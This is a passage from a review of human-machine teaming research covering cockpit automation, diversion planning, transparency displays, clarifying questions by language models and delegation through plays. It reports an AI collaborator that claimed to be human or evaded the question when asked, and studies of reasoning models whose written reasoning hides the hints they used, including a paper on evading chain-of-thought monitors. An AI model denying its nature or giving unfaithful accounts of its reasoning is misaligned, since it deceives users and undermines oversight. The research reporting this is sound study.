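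Riley claimed that any pilot could learn the system in ten to fifteen minutes, compared with weeks for a conventional one. This is the developer's own figure, and quick learning doesn't show that pilots make fewer errors after months of use. Honeywell claimed that mode errors were impossible because the new logic had no modes, but pilots could still enter the wrong target. Airliner interfaces have changed little since then, partly because a new design carries certification risk and requires airlines to retrain their pilots.

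A crash in Colombia in December 1995 shows why the display step matters and why it is not enough. The crew of American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, wanted to fly to a nearby radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified as R. In the flight computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá more than 100 miles away. On a 757, a proposed route appears on the map as a dashed line until a pilot executes it. Colombian investigators found that one pilot executed the change without having the other verify it. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá and later hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

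The crew could see the computer's interpretation on a display and reject it, but they were busy with a late change of runway. Confirmation only helps if operators compare the display with what they intended. It also works better for large errors than for small ones. A route to the wrong continent is easy to spot, but a waypoint ten miles from the right one may look fine on the map. And if operators have the wrong goal in mind, they will confirm a correct interpretation of the command without noticing the mistake.

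### The cost of talking

Each check and question also takes the operator's attention away from other work. In the NASA experiment with 18 crews, ground operators rerouted other aircraft around storms as a side task. When a captain asked for help, they concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others. NASA concluded that anyone helping a flight in trouble should hand over their other flights, as airline dispatchers often do already.

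Two-way communication also takes time. In NASA's later ground station trials, participants dealt with about six diversions in 50 minutes. If negotiating with the planner added two minutes to each diversion, negotiation would take up 12 of the 50 minutes. Hussein and colleagues describe a simple model in which the effort of managing a group of robots is the time needed for one robot multiplied by a function of the number that need attention. In the simplest case, doubling that number doubles the time. Hussein and colleagues also warn that delegating tasks can be slow and potentially unsafe when the operator is already overloaded, which is often when the operator most needs to delegate.

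A badly timed message interrupts other work. NASA's speech system talked over people, and one participant found its announcements of new routes monotonous during diversion planning. Whether an interruption is welcome also depends on who receives it. Dispatchers were eager for the extra information in the ground station, while pilots were more cautious about interruptions from the ground.

Settling as much as possible beforehand is probably the most effective way to reduce this burden. A commuter could tell a navigation system before leaving home to switch freeways whenever that saves five minutes, but to ask before using side streets, so that nobody has to negotiate in traffic. However, people can only make agreements about situations they foresee. An unusual problem still requires a conversation, and it is likely to come up when there is little time for one.

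If the machine has to communicate during the work, it can wait for a pause. NASA's researchers suggest that a camera do this between photographs and a car between turns. Iqbal and Bailey (2008) tested this idea on computer users and found that people were less frustrated by notifications, and reacted to them faster, when the software held them until a break in the task. A cockpit emergency has fewer harmless pauses than office work, and urgent messages such as fuel warnings can't be delayed.

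Someone or something therefore has to decide which messages can wait. Battiste and colleagues propose a software agent that would manage communications by keeping track of goals, answering "what if" questions and judging when to interrupt. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already proposed a rule for a similar decision. The software estimates how likely it is that the user has a particular goal and compares the expected benefits and harms of acting, asking and doing nothing. It acts when the goal seems very likely, asks when it seems less likely, and does nothing when it seems unlikely. An agent that manages messages could weigh the harm of a delay against the harm of an interruption in the same way.

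Coordination becomes harder still when team members are far apart. *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed HMT* proposes software support for such teams. Its researchers interviewed three astronauts, two astrogeologists and four people with experience of space robotics, who identified problems with communication, training, distributed teamwork and system complexity. The researchers then built these problems into a simulated mission involving ground control, the International Space Station, a team on the Moon and a rover on Mars. Signals to Mars take several minutes each way, so an AI manager there would have to decide what to send long before it could receive an answer.

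A communications manager partly conflicts with NASA's avoidance of intent inferencing, because deciding whether someone is too busy to listen requires some inference. Designers could limit that inference by relying on what the system can observe directly, such as whether the operator is transmitting on the radio or has an unfinished checklist open. This would miss an operator who is silently working through a problem, so the operator should also be able to tell the machine to wait.

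### Machines that volunteer information

A machine that gives information only when asked avoids most interruptions, but the operator has to work out what to ask. Researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and requesting it "pulling". The drone crews that Demir and colleagues studied pushed less information when a software agent filled one of the roles.

Later experiments with simulated drone crews examined whether people could learn to communicate better. In one, 30 teams of three, each including a researcher who played an autonomous agent, flew missions in which the researchers introduced failures. Some teams first trained with a member who set an example by passing on information at the right time. These teams later volunteered more information relative to what they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Other teams learned about the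 agent's shortcomings instead. Their trust in it held up better, but they performed no better than teams with neither kind of training.

This suggests that one well-timed communicator can improve a whole team's habits. However, a person decided what the "agent" would say, so the experiment does not show that software could choose the right information or the right moment to share it. People may also respond differently to a teammate they believe is a machine. In another experiment with the same arrangement, humans volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more when equipment failed, but both measures fell between humans and the supposed AI.

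*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, a 2025 experiment, found that as the task became harder, communication increased slightly in all-human teams but decreased in teams with an AI teammate. The decrease occurred even though the AI, which controlled thrust, communicated more often and for longer than the human participants did. The experimenters suggest that this decrease may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. Alternatively, people may have talked less because the collaboration was already going badly.

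### Language models that ask questions

NASA's 2017 station accepted a limited set of spoken commands. Language models have largely removed the limit on vocabulary, so a dispatcher could now type that the patient needs a cardiac unit and that ten extra minutes in the air are acceptable. But the software still has to detect when a request leaves out something important, and recent research on clarifying questions shows that this is a separate skill.

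*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) looks at people who state the wrong goal because they misunderstand what a machine can do. For example, someone who thinks a robot can't open doors might ask it to wait outside a room when they want it to go in. The researchers gave language models a person's plan and conflicting descriptions of the robot, then asked them to identify the person's goals, with and without a chance to ask questions first. The models rarely asked questions unprompted, did poorly with incomplete and conflicting information, and often added goals when they were unsure. Asking questions helped significantly under certain conditions.

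In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent's performance often levelled off or fell as it asked more questions. Extra questions took the user's effort and filled the agent's working context with irrelevant or unusable answers. The study used 700 programming tasks with missing information and let the agent question a simulated user before starting work. The researchers used Shapley values, which average what a piece of information adds across different combinations of the others, to estimate how strongly each kind of information was associated with success.

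Benchmarks have started to measure how well AI systems ask questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well assistants support their users' control, deducts four of ten points if the assistant's questions miss the most critical unknown. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, records how often an agent asks questions, how many it asks and how much its performance improves per question. It also varies the agent's estimate of how burdensome a question is. The gain per question would be useful for evaluating a dispatch system if it also accounted for the dispatcher's time.

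*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. In the Cheyenne example, suppose the planner thinks the dispatcher's medical weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The answer would provide one bit of information but change nothing, because Cheyenne wins at both weights. If the two equally likely weights are 0.3 and 0.5, the answer still provides one bit, but it also determines where the aircraft lands. The planner should therefore ask about weights only when the plausible values fall on both sides of 0.4.

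An assistant's questions may also affect how carefully people check its answer. An assistant that has asked about someone's needs can seem to have understood them, even if its answer is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) sets up an online experiment that can test for this. Participants work through three everyday decisions with an assistant that either asks questions first or answers straight away. Each person receives one correct answer and two with a planted mistake. In one scenario, the brief states three constraints and the assistant asks two questions, so the mistake can concern something it asked about or something it didn't. Similar tests with dispatchers would be valuable, because a question that made them check less could do more harm than good.

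*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports field experiments in which people made advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Teams with an AI communicated a lot and edited little from the start. They kept talking about the task throughout the session, while human teams talked about it less as the session went on. The AI teams produced better text, and the human teams produced better images. Although the AI conversed fluently, it did not reliably answer truthfully when participants asked whether it was human. Its first response was to admit being an AI in 37 sessions, claim to be human in 28 and evade the question in 32. Most participants still said afterwards that they had recognized what their partner was.

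These studies show that language models can overcome the fixed vocabulary of 2017. They provide much less evidence about unreliable speech input, because the clarification studies mostly used typed or simulated conversations. Speech recognition has improved much since 2017, but a designer would still have to test it with radio noise, regional accents and several people talking at once. Some restrictions on vocabulary are also worth keeping, as pilots and controllers do when they use standard phrases because each has one agreed meaning.

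Fluent language does not guarantee shared understanding either. Suppose the dispatcher asks for somewhere with a good hospital that isn't too far, and the system replies that it will prioritize medical care while keeping the flight short. That reply could describe a medical weight of 0.3 or 0.6, and the choice of weight determines whether the planner selects Denver or Cheyenne. The reply may also misdescribe what the planner is doing, if the language model passed on a different weight from the one its wording suggests. The dispatcher can catch the misunderstanding if the system displays the weights it has set and the resulting airport before it sends the route.

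## Transparency: what the machine shows, how much and when

The dispatcher can correct a planner's priorities only if they are visible. Explaining why the machine made one recommendation or took one action is only part of transparency.

### More than explanation

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) argues that researchers had largely confined transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. If the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, the hovering makes sense. If it shows that the robot is returning to base, the operator can tell at once that something is wrong. In both cases the operator needs only a label for the current task, not an account of the robot's reasons.

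Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force's research office, sorts what a robot should convey about itself into four "models":

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and the general rules it follows, including whether and when it might override a human instruction.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities in the present conditions and its errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions and which data it uses.
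- The environment model covers what it has detected about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

The analytical model matters most when the operator has information about the data that the robot lacks. Suppose a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to find emergency zones, and the operator learns that someone has tampered with the sensors. If the operator understands how the robot uses the sensor readings, they can take over more of the navigation.

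A machine can also explain its choices well and still be opaque. The planner in the invented fog case could have given a sound reason for its choice of airport even if the screen did not show that the weather feed had stopped.

### Three levels for one recommendation

A year later, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme that most later experiments have used. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and anticipating, and sets out what a display must show about the machine to support each of these. At level 1, the display shows the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its predictions, with their uncertainty and the chance of success.

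For the recommendation to divert to Cheyenne, the display might contain the following. The times and the fuel figure are invented.

| Level | What the dispatcher would see |
|---|---|
| 1: what the machine is doing | Proposes Cheyenne; the route is a dashed line because nobody has sent it yet |
| 2: why | Medical care has the highest priority, and Cheyenne's trauma centre is three nautical miles from the airport; Denver is closer to the aircraft but its trauma centre is further from the runway |
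| 3: what to expect | Landing in 24 minutes, patient in hospital in about 40, 55 minutes of fuel left on landing |
| 3: uncertainty | Up to six minutes later if the storm moves east; the planner has no current information on whether the trauma centre has room |

Each stage in Endsley's account builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so a display can skip one. For example, someone who has to decide quickly may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

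They also warn against measuring transparency by how much people trust the machine. A display that reveals an unreliable planner ought to reduce trust in it. They judge it by the operator's decisions, in a way borrowed from signal detection theory, which separates the different kinds of right and wrong response:

| | Operator accepts the recommendation | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Proper use | Disuse |
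| Recommendation is wrong | Misuse | Proper rejection |

A good display should reduce both disuse and misuse. One that merely persuades operators to accept the machine's plans will reduce disuse but increase misuse. In a fifth outcome, the operator correctly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. A display that only exposes the machine's mistakes does nothing to prevent this.

### Why raw scores mislead

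In the simplified example with a medical weight of 0.6, Cheyenne scored 0.78 and Denver 0.68. The difference of 0.10 has no unit, and a hurried reader might take 0.78 for a 78% chance of a safe landing. NASA instead adopted plain English descriptions, which avoid that misreading. However, categories like "good" and "fair" can make two almost identical airports look different if they fall on either side of a boundary. Dispatchers already think in minutes and fuel, so numbers in those units may serve them better than scores or adjectives.

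Real probabilities are also hard to interpret. An increase in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1 and cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. People also choose differently when the same figure is presented as a loss rather than a gain. Chen and colleagues conclude from the research that designers should consider showing ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities, and that people usually compare uncertainties more easily when they are shown graphically. They admit that the literature is far from clear. Some studies found that frequencies ("five flights in a hundred") improve judgment, and others found that they don't.

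They also advise military designers to present outcomes as the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, since people take more risks when they think about losses. This is a questionable rule for transparency, because designers would be choosing the wording for its effect on the decision. Showing both numbers would take little extra space.

The best examples show the machine's reasons in a form the operator can read at a glance. Kilgore and Voshell proposed a map for an operator choosing among uncrewed vehicles. The sooner a vehicle could arrive, the larger its icon, and the better its equipment suited the task, the more solid the icon looked. If the nearest vehicle lacked the right sensor, it would appear large but faint, and the operator could see why the machine had not chosen it. Graphics can also be hard to interpret. De Visser and colleagues used panels, colours and positions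 to combine five kinds of evidence about trustworthiness in one icon. Chen and colleagues point out that users would have to memorize many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look nearly the same.

### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the three levels with college students who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant completed eight missions with only the basic plan information, eight with the agent's reasons added, and eight with its predictions and their uncertainty also added. In three missions in each set of eight, the first plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

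Someone who always took the first plan would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants made better decisions as the display showed more information, and Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that misuse and disuse both fell. Participants did not take longer to answer, and they reported no extra workload.

The result is encouraging, but the conditions favoured transparency. The agent was wrong three times in eight, so participants had much more reason to check its explanations than a dispatcher would after months of good advice. The errors also came from facts that the agent lacked and the participants had, so participants could find them by comparing the agent's reasoning with those facts. A fault in the agent's calculation might be harder to spot.

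Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a revised screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants again did best with the most information, and the gain was clearest when they had to reject a wrong plan. This time they answered more slowly. They also rated the display less usable when it included uncertainty, even though they made better decisions with it, so people's preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display.

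A second line of research used a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through four displays. The Army group's 2018 review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, reports that people better understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state when the display included the robot's predictions. The effects on situation awareness were modest, with eta squared (roughly, the share of variation in scores associated with the display) at about 0.06. Adding information about uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit.

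Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when level 3 was added, even though the display with levels 1 and 2 already included the main reason for its action. This part of the result doesn't fit the scheme neatly. People may work out why a machine is doing something partly from the outcome it predicts.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest warning about detail. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour". In the first of two experiments, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative.

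Participants who saw the short reason accepted fewer bad suggestions and chose better routes, with no increase in reported workload. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit, and performance was about the same as with no reason. Participants who saw no reason, and those who saw both the reason and the report's age, reported more trust in RoboLeader than those who saw only the reason.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Showing RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect, and the outcome depended more on the person. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse than others when the display included reasons.

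Given these findings, the timestamp suggested earlier might not have been enough to keep the dispatcher from relying on the stale weather feed. A report's age is useful in principle, but a busy person can't judge from "1 hour" whether the fog has probably cleared. A better message would compare the report's age with the usual interval between reports: "Last weather report three hours old; normally hourly."

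Most of these participants were novices, and Lyons advises caution with brief studies of people who lack deep knowledge of the system. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), who doubt that laboratory data predict performance in complex systems, tested transparency with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. Their *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* supports displays that show what the automation of individual plant components is doing. The benefits were less consistent for more complex automation, where designers most want help.

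### Where the findings conflict

The studies agree more about how transparency affects decisions than about its drawbacks or its effect on trust. Helldin and colleagues had participants classify targets with an automated aid and found a trade-off that the vehicle-planning experiment did not.

| Experiment | Information added | Workload and speed | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, vehicle planning | Reasons, then predictions with uncertainty | No change | Rose |
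| Stowers and colleagues, vehicle planning | Predictions, then uncertainty | Same workload, slower answers | Rose with more information, but uncertainty added no clear gain |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, squad robot | Reasons, predictions, then uncertainty | No change in workload | Highest with predictions; uncertainty made no significant difference |
| Wright and colleagues, first convoy experiment | A reason, then the age of the report | No increase in workload from the reason | Lowest with the reason alone |
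| Helldin and colleagues, target classification | Sensor accuracy and uncertainty | More workload, slower decisions | Rose |

Studies disagree partly because they use "transparency" for different kinds of added information. In one experiment the highest level adds a prediction that saves the operator a calculation, and in another it adds a number the operator has to interpret, so the effects are unlikely to be the same. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, an Australian defence review of five early studies, concluded that showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance but that the highest level did not always produce the best outcome. She called for research into the psychological mechanisms, because without understanding them nobody can predict which extra information will help.

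A later systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covered 17 controlled experiments. It found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The evidence for these benefits was weaker when people only monitored the machine. This limitation matters for a dispatcher following 30 aircraft, who spends much of the time monitoring and only occasionally considers a diversion.

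Evidence from outside human factors is less favourable. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Neither an explanation from the system nor a statement of its confidence made a significant difference. Many of the experiments had people classify or judge single cases, with no continuing mission to follow, so the result doesn't overturn the military findings. It does suggest that adding an explanation to a decision aid will usually achieve little.

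### How much to show, and when

Shively describes the problem as giving pilots enough information that they are not uninformed or misinformed, but not so much that they are overloaded. The right amount depends on how much time the pilot has. At a typical silent reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a 120-word rationale takes half a minute to read. A pilot with an hour of fuel has time for that, but a pilot responding to a stall does not.

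Much of the information does not have to appear at the moment of decision. Lyons expects training to convey much of the intentional and analytical models. Holder and colleagues cite Miller's term "displaced transparency", the idea that users can come to understand a machine by observing it or discussing its past and future actions. They also recommend that users see the system fail before they depend on it. A dispatcher who has practised with the planner already knows that it has no live data on hospital capacity, so the screen needs only a short reminder.

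For a diversion, a designer could divide the rest like this:

| When | What to show |
|---|---|
| Before the shift | What the planner is for, which data it uses, where it has failed |
| At once | The proposed airport, the expected arrival, the main reason, and any sign that the planner is outside its competence |
| On request | All the ratings and weights, the other airports, the source and age of each item of data |
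| Afterwards | A complete record of what the planner computed, what it displayed and what the dispatcher did |

Showing information only on request keeps the screen clear, but it depends on the operator suspecting that something is wrong. People who trust the machine too much are the least likely to ask. Warnings about missing data or unusual conditions should therefore appear without a request, even if they leave less space for the machine's reasons for its recommendation. The designer has to keep these warnings rare, because operators soon stop noticing a warning that accompanies every recommendation.

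When there is very little time, level 2, the machine's reasons, is probably the first thing to leave out. But operators need those reasons to notice that the machine has used the wrong constraint. If they regularly have no time to read them, they cannot properly check the machine's choice, even with a better display.

### Systems that learn

The diversion planner can show its reasons because it adds up weighted ratings, so a list of the ratings and weights describes the actual calculation. NASA researchers suggested in 2017 that neural networks might be unable to do the same. A neural network computes its output from a very large number of values set during training, and usually no single value corresponds to a consideration such as the distance to a hospital.

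Language models can give reasons for any answer in fluent prose, but those reasons may be plausible without describing how the model reached the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the factors it mentions are the ones that produced the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a model from the AI company Anthropic added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one adds the last digits and carries the one. That method also gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

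Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured the problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The test has three steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the answer changes to match the hint, check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

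On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Unfaithful accounts also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of faithfulness. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ considerably in newer systems.

Other work from the same year limits how far the result extends. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues, distinguishes reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning it needs to reach one. The text is much more informative when a task is hard enough that the model has to work through it in writing. Using a hint in a multiple-choice question requires no such work. Written reasoning can therefore be valuable evidence about a machine's behaviour, but an operator cannot easily tell which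 kind is on the screen.

In a safety-critical system, it is better not to rely on a language model's explanation of its own decisions. A conventional planner can choose the airport and record its calculation, and the language model can put that record into words. Operators can also test a reason directly. If the display gives the trauma centre as the main reason for choosing Cheyenne, the dispatcher can mark the centre as closed and run the planner again. If Cheyenne still comes first by a wide margin, the trauma centre was not decisive.

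The same test works on a neural network that accepts changed inputs. However, a single result is weaker evidence, because the network may respond differently to a slightly different case and an input altered by hand may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Explanations that increase wrong reliance

Even a faithful explanation can make people accept bad advice. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found an early sign of this in a study where participants used an unreliable aid to look for a soldier in photographs of woodland. Participants distrusted the aid after seeing it make mistakes, but those who had learned why it might err trusted it more. Lyons cites the study as evidence that such information helps people calibrate their trust, but Dzindolet and colleagues reported that it increased reliance even when reliance was unwarranted.

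Research on language models has found the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's confidence was closer to the model's own when the wording reflected how confident the model was.

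The drone planner whose reasons doubled compliance belongs with this evidence. An experiment can't show whether a display informs people or only convinces them unless enough of the recommendations are wrong.

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. When checking took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation did not help. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

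This account also fits the convoy results fairly well, since "Dense Fog ahead" is easy to compare with a map and an unexplained "1 hour" is not. It suggests that designers should choose reasons the operator can check quickly. The dispatcher can check "Trauma centre three miles from the runway" in seconds. "Cheyenne offers the best overall balance for this patient" sounds more complete, but the dispatcher can check it only by planning the diversion again.

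### What the machine needs to know about the operator

Two-way communication also requires some transparency from operator to machine, for which Lyons adds two models. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much the machine may currently do alone. The human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and physical condition. In each case he wants the machine to show the operator what it has understood.

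Chen's group later extended its scheme to work both ways, with person and machine each sharing goals, reasoning and predictions. The squad robot's display already takes a first step by showing the robot's estimate of what the soldiers are doing. If they have taken cover and the display shows them advancing, they know that the robot's next action may be wrong. The researchers had not yet tested a version that let the soldiers correct the estimate. Holder and colleagues note that few studies have examined transparency from users to the machine.

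Some of this information is much harder to obtain than the rest. The operator can set the division of tasks explicitly, but workload and fatigue have to be inferred, often from heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. These signals have several possible causes. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and heart rate rises under stress but also after climbing stairs.

An overload detector that seems accurate may still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a dispatcher is overloaded for 5% of a shift, and the detector flags 90% of the overloaded moments and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 overloaded ones and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct. If the machine takes over tasks at every alarm, it will usually take work from a dispatcher who was coping.

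Lyons suggests that a machine might offer help when it detects frustration, recommend more autonomy for itself when workload is high, and even take control when fatigue threatens safety. Given those error rates, the machine's response should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Delaying a routine message does little harm if the detector is wrong, but taking the controls from an alert pilot could cause an accident and would conflict with the operator's authority over the division of work.

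Monitoring also creates a privacy problem, because employers would also want the records that help the machine time its messages. Operators who expect a fatigue score to appear in a performance review have a reason to defeat the sensor, which would make the data less useful for safety. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals treat a pilot's fatigue as a physical state, which the ban does not cover. Designers can go further than the Act by processing the signals on the spot, deleting them after use and keeping them out of personnel files.

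The machine should also show what it has inferred about the operator. A line such as "Holding three routine messages while you handle flight 212" shows the dispatcher both the inference and its effect, so the dispatcher can release the messages if the inference is wrong.

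## Operator-directed division of work: plays and working agreements

When a machine holds back messages because the dispatcher seems busy, it slightly changes the division of work without being told to. Under NASA's third requirement, the operator makes decisions like this.

### Why a fixed division fails

On a quiet evening with 30 flights, a dispatcher has time to choose every diversion airport and benefits from the practice. When a storm closes two airports and six flights need new destinations at once, pilots have to wait if the dispatcher still makes every choice. If the designers permanently gave the choice to the software, the dispatcher would cope with the storm but would spend quiet evenings watching the software and be out of practice when it failed.

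With adaptable automation, the operator decides when the machine should do more or less. With adaptive automation, the machine makes that change itself in response to a trigger, such as an event, a new phase of the mission, a drop in the operator's performance or a physical sign of overload.

Adaptive automation can disorient operators because they have to keep track of who is doing what as well as the work itself. Suppose the software detects a heavy workload and takes over the choice of airport while the dispatcher is still comparing two. The dispatcher may miss the change and send the pilot a second, conflicting route, or may notice it and assume that the software has told the pilot, when nobody has.

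The machine can also react to its own effect on the operator. Suppose it takes over a task when the dispatcher's measured workload rises above 80 on a 100-point scale, and gives the task back when the workload drops below 60. At a reading of 82, the machine takes a task that accounts for 25 points, and the reading falls to 57. The machine then returns the task, the reading goes back to 82, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, designers can make the gap between the thresholds larger than the load of the task, or have the machine keep the task for a minimum time.

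Whoever reassigns a task, someone has to pick it up partway through. In a NASA experiment with 35 airline pilots, Battiste and colleagues tested whether it helps to have followed the flight beforehand. In one condition, the participant worked as a dispatcher until a flight got into trouble, then handed off the other flights and acted as its first officer from the ground. In the other, the participant received the troubled flight with only a brief message that it needed help. Performance did not differ between the conditions, and the researchers suggest that the ground station's displays let people catch up fairly quickly. This is encouraging for handovers in general, but it doesn't prove that the two arrangements are equally good. The participants also knew that they were taking over, which an operator may not know when software returns a task without alerting them.

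### Calling a play

A play is a named plan, prepared in advance, that bundles a goal, a procedure and a division of tasks. The operator calls it with one command, much as a sports team calls a rehearsed move. NASA's ground station had 13 plays for different events. According to Brandt and colleagues, a medical emergency would go like this:

1. A pilot radios that a passenger is critically ill, and it becomes clear that the flight has to divert.
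2. The dispatcher selects the Medical Emergency play.
3. The play loads its preset weights and starts the diversion planner.
4. A checklist appears on the screen, with the dispatcher's tasks in white and the machine's in blue.
5. The planner recommends Cheyenne, and the dispatcher can accept it, look at other airports or adjust the weights.
6. Once the dispatcher and pilot agree on an airport, the dispatcher sends the route.
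7. The dispatcher decides how closely to follow the flight from then on, and either leaves its alert at amber or red or lowers it to green.

By selecting the play, the dispatcher tells the software what the goal is, which factors matter most and who does what. The checklist also makes the procedure harder to overlook. When NASA gave participants the procedure on paper instead, one was sometimes too busy to look at it.

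A play that includes the operator's goal lets the machine do more than load settings. NASA researchers imagined a baseball play for a camera, in which the photographer enters the team colours and a position on the field before the game. If the photographer then says "play at second", the camera focuses at the right distance and on the right player. It could also take the picture when the bat hits the ball, which is too fast for a person to catch reliably, and warn the photographer if there isn't enough light to freeze the action. An ordinary sports mode changes the settings but has no information about the picture the photographer wants.

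NASA's first plays were simple checklists. Brandt and colleagues were working on versions with branch points and different levels of automation. Branches matter because events rarely follow one sequence. For example, the patient may recover, or Cheyenne may close while the flight is on its way there.

### Delegating at different levels

The idea of a playbook for automation came from earlier work on delegation. In 2007, Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, took the way people delegate to each other as their model. A manager can hand over a whole job in one sentence or specify a few of the steps and leave the rest to a subordinate. Miller and Parasuraman argue that a machine can support this only if it shares a hierarchical task model with its supervisor, meaning that both break the job down into the same tasks and subtasks. For a diversion,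 part of such a model might be:

- Get the sick passenger to hospital
  - Choose an airport
    - Find the airports within fuel range
    - Compare medical care and arrival time
  - Plan the route
  - Arrange the arrival
    - Send the route to the pilot
    - Alert the hospital

The dispatcher could delegate the whole job, delegate it with a constraint such as avoiding Denver, or choose the airport and delegate only the route. The shared model prevents misunderstandings about what each task includes. Without it, a dispatcher who tells the machine to arrange the arrival may expect it to alert the hospital, while the software only sends the route.

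Miller and Parasuraman also redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks, so a system does not have a single level. NASA's ground station, for example, monitors flights by itself and recommends airports, but leaves it to the dispatcher to send the route. *Designing by Degree*, a study of an uncrewed naval vessel, compares three such patterns. In the first, the operator delegates tasks throughout; in the second, the operator delegates goals throughout; and the third mixes levels of automation across the stages of a decision. The researchers developed these patterns as a common language for designers, engineers, command staff and policymakers, and evaluated them with experts in the field.

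### From RoboFlag to IMPACT

Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions, but the best-known tests of delegation used a game called RoboFlag, in which one person supervises a team of simulated robots trying to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) ran three experiments with up to eight robots per side, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants could call plays (automated behaviours) or steer robots manually by setting points for them to travel to.

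In the first experiment, participants faced an opponent that unpredictably attacked or defended. They won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the operator's commands could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

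Perhaps participants with eight robots had no time to use the extra options, since deciding how to control a robot is itself work. But the opponent also had eight robots, which made the game harder too. Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it many times with random variation. Its estimates of how workload changed between interfaces closely matched what participants experienced. A model like this could help designers estimate whether an interface will overload people before they build it.

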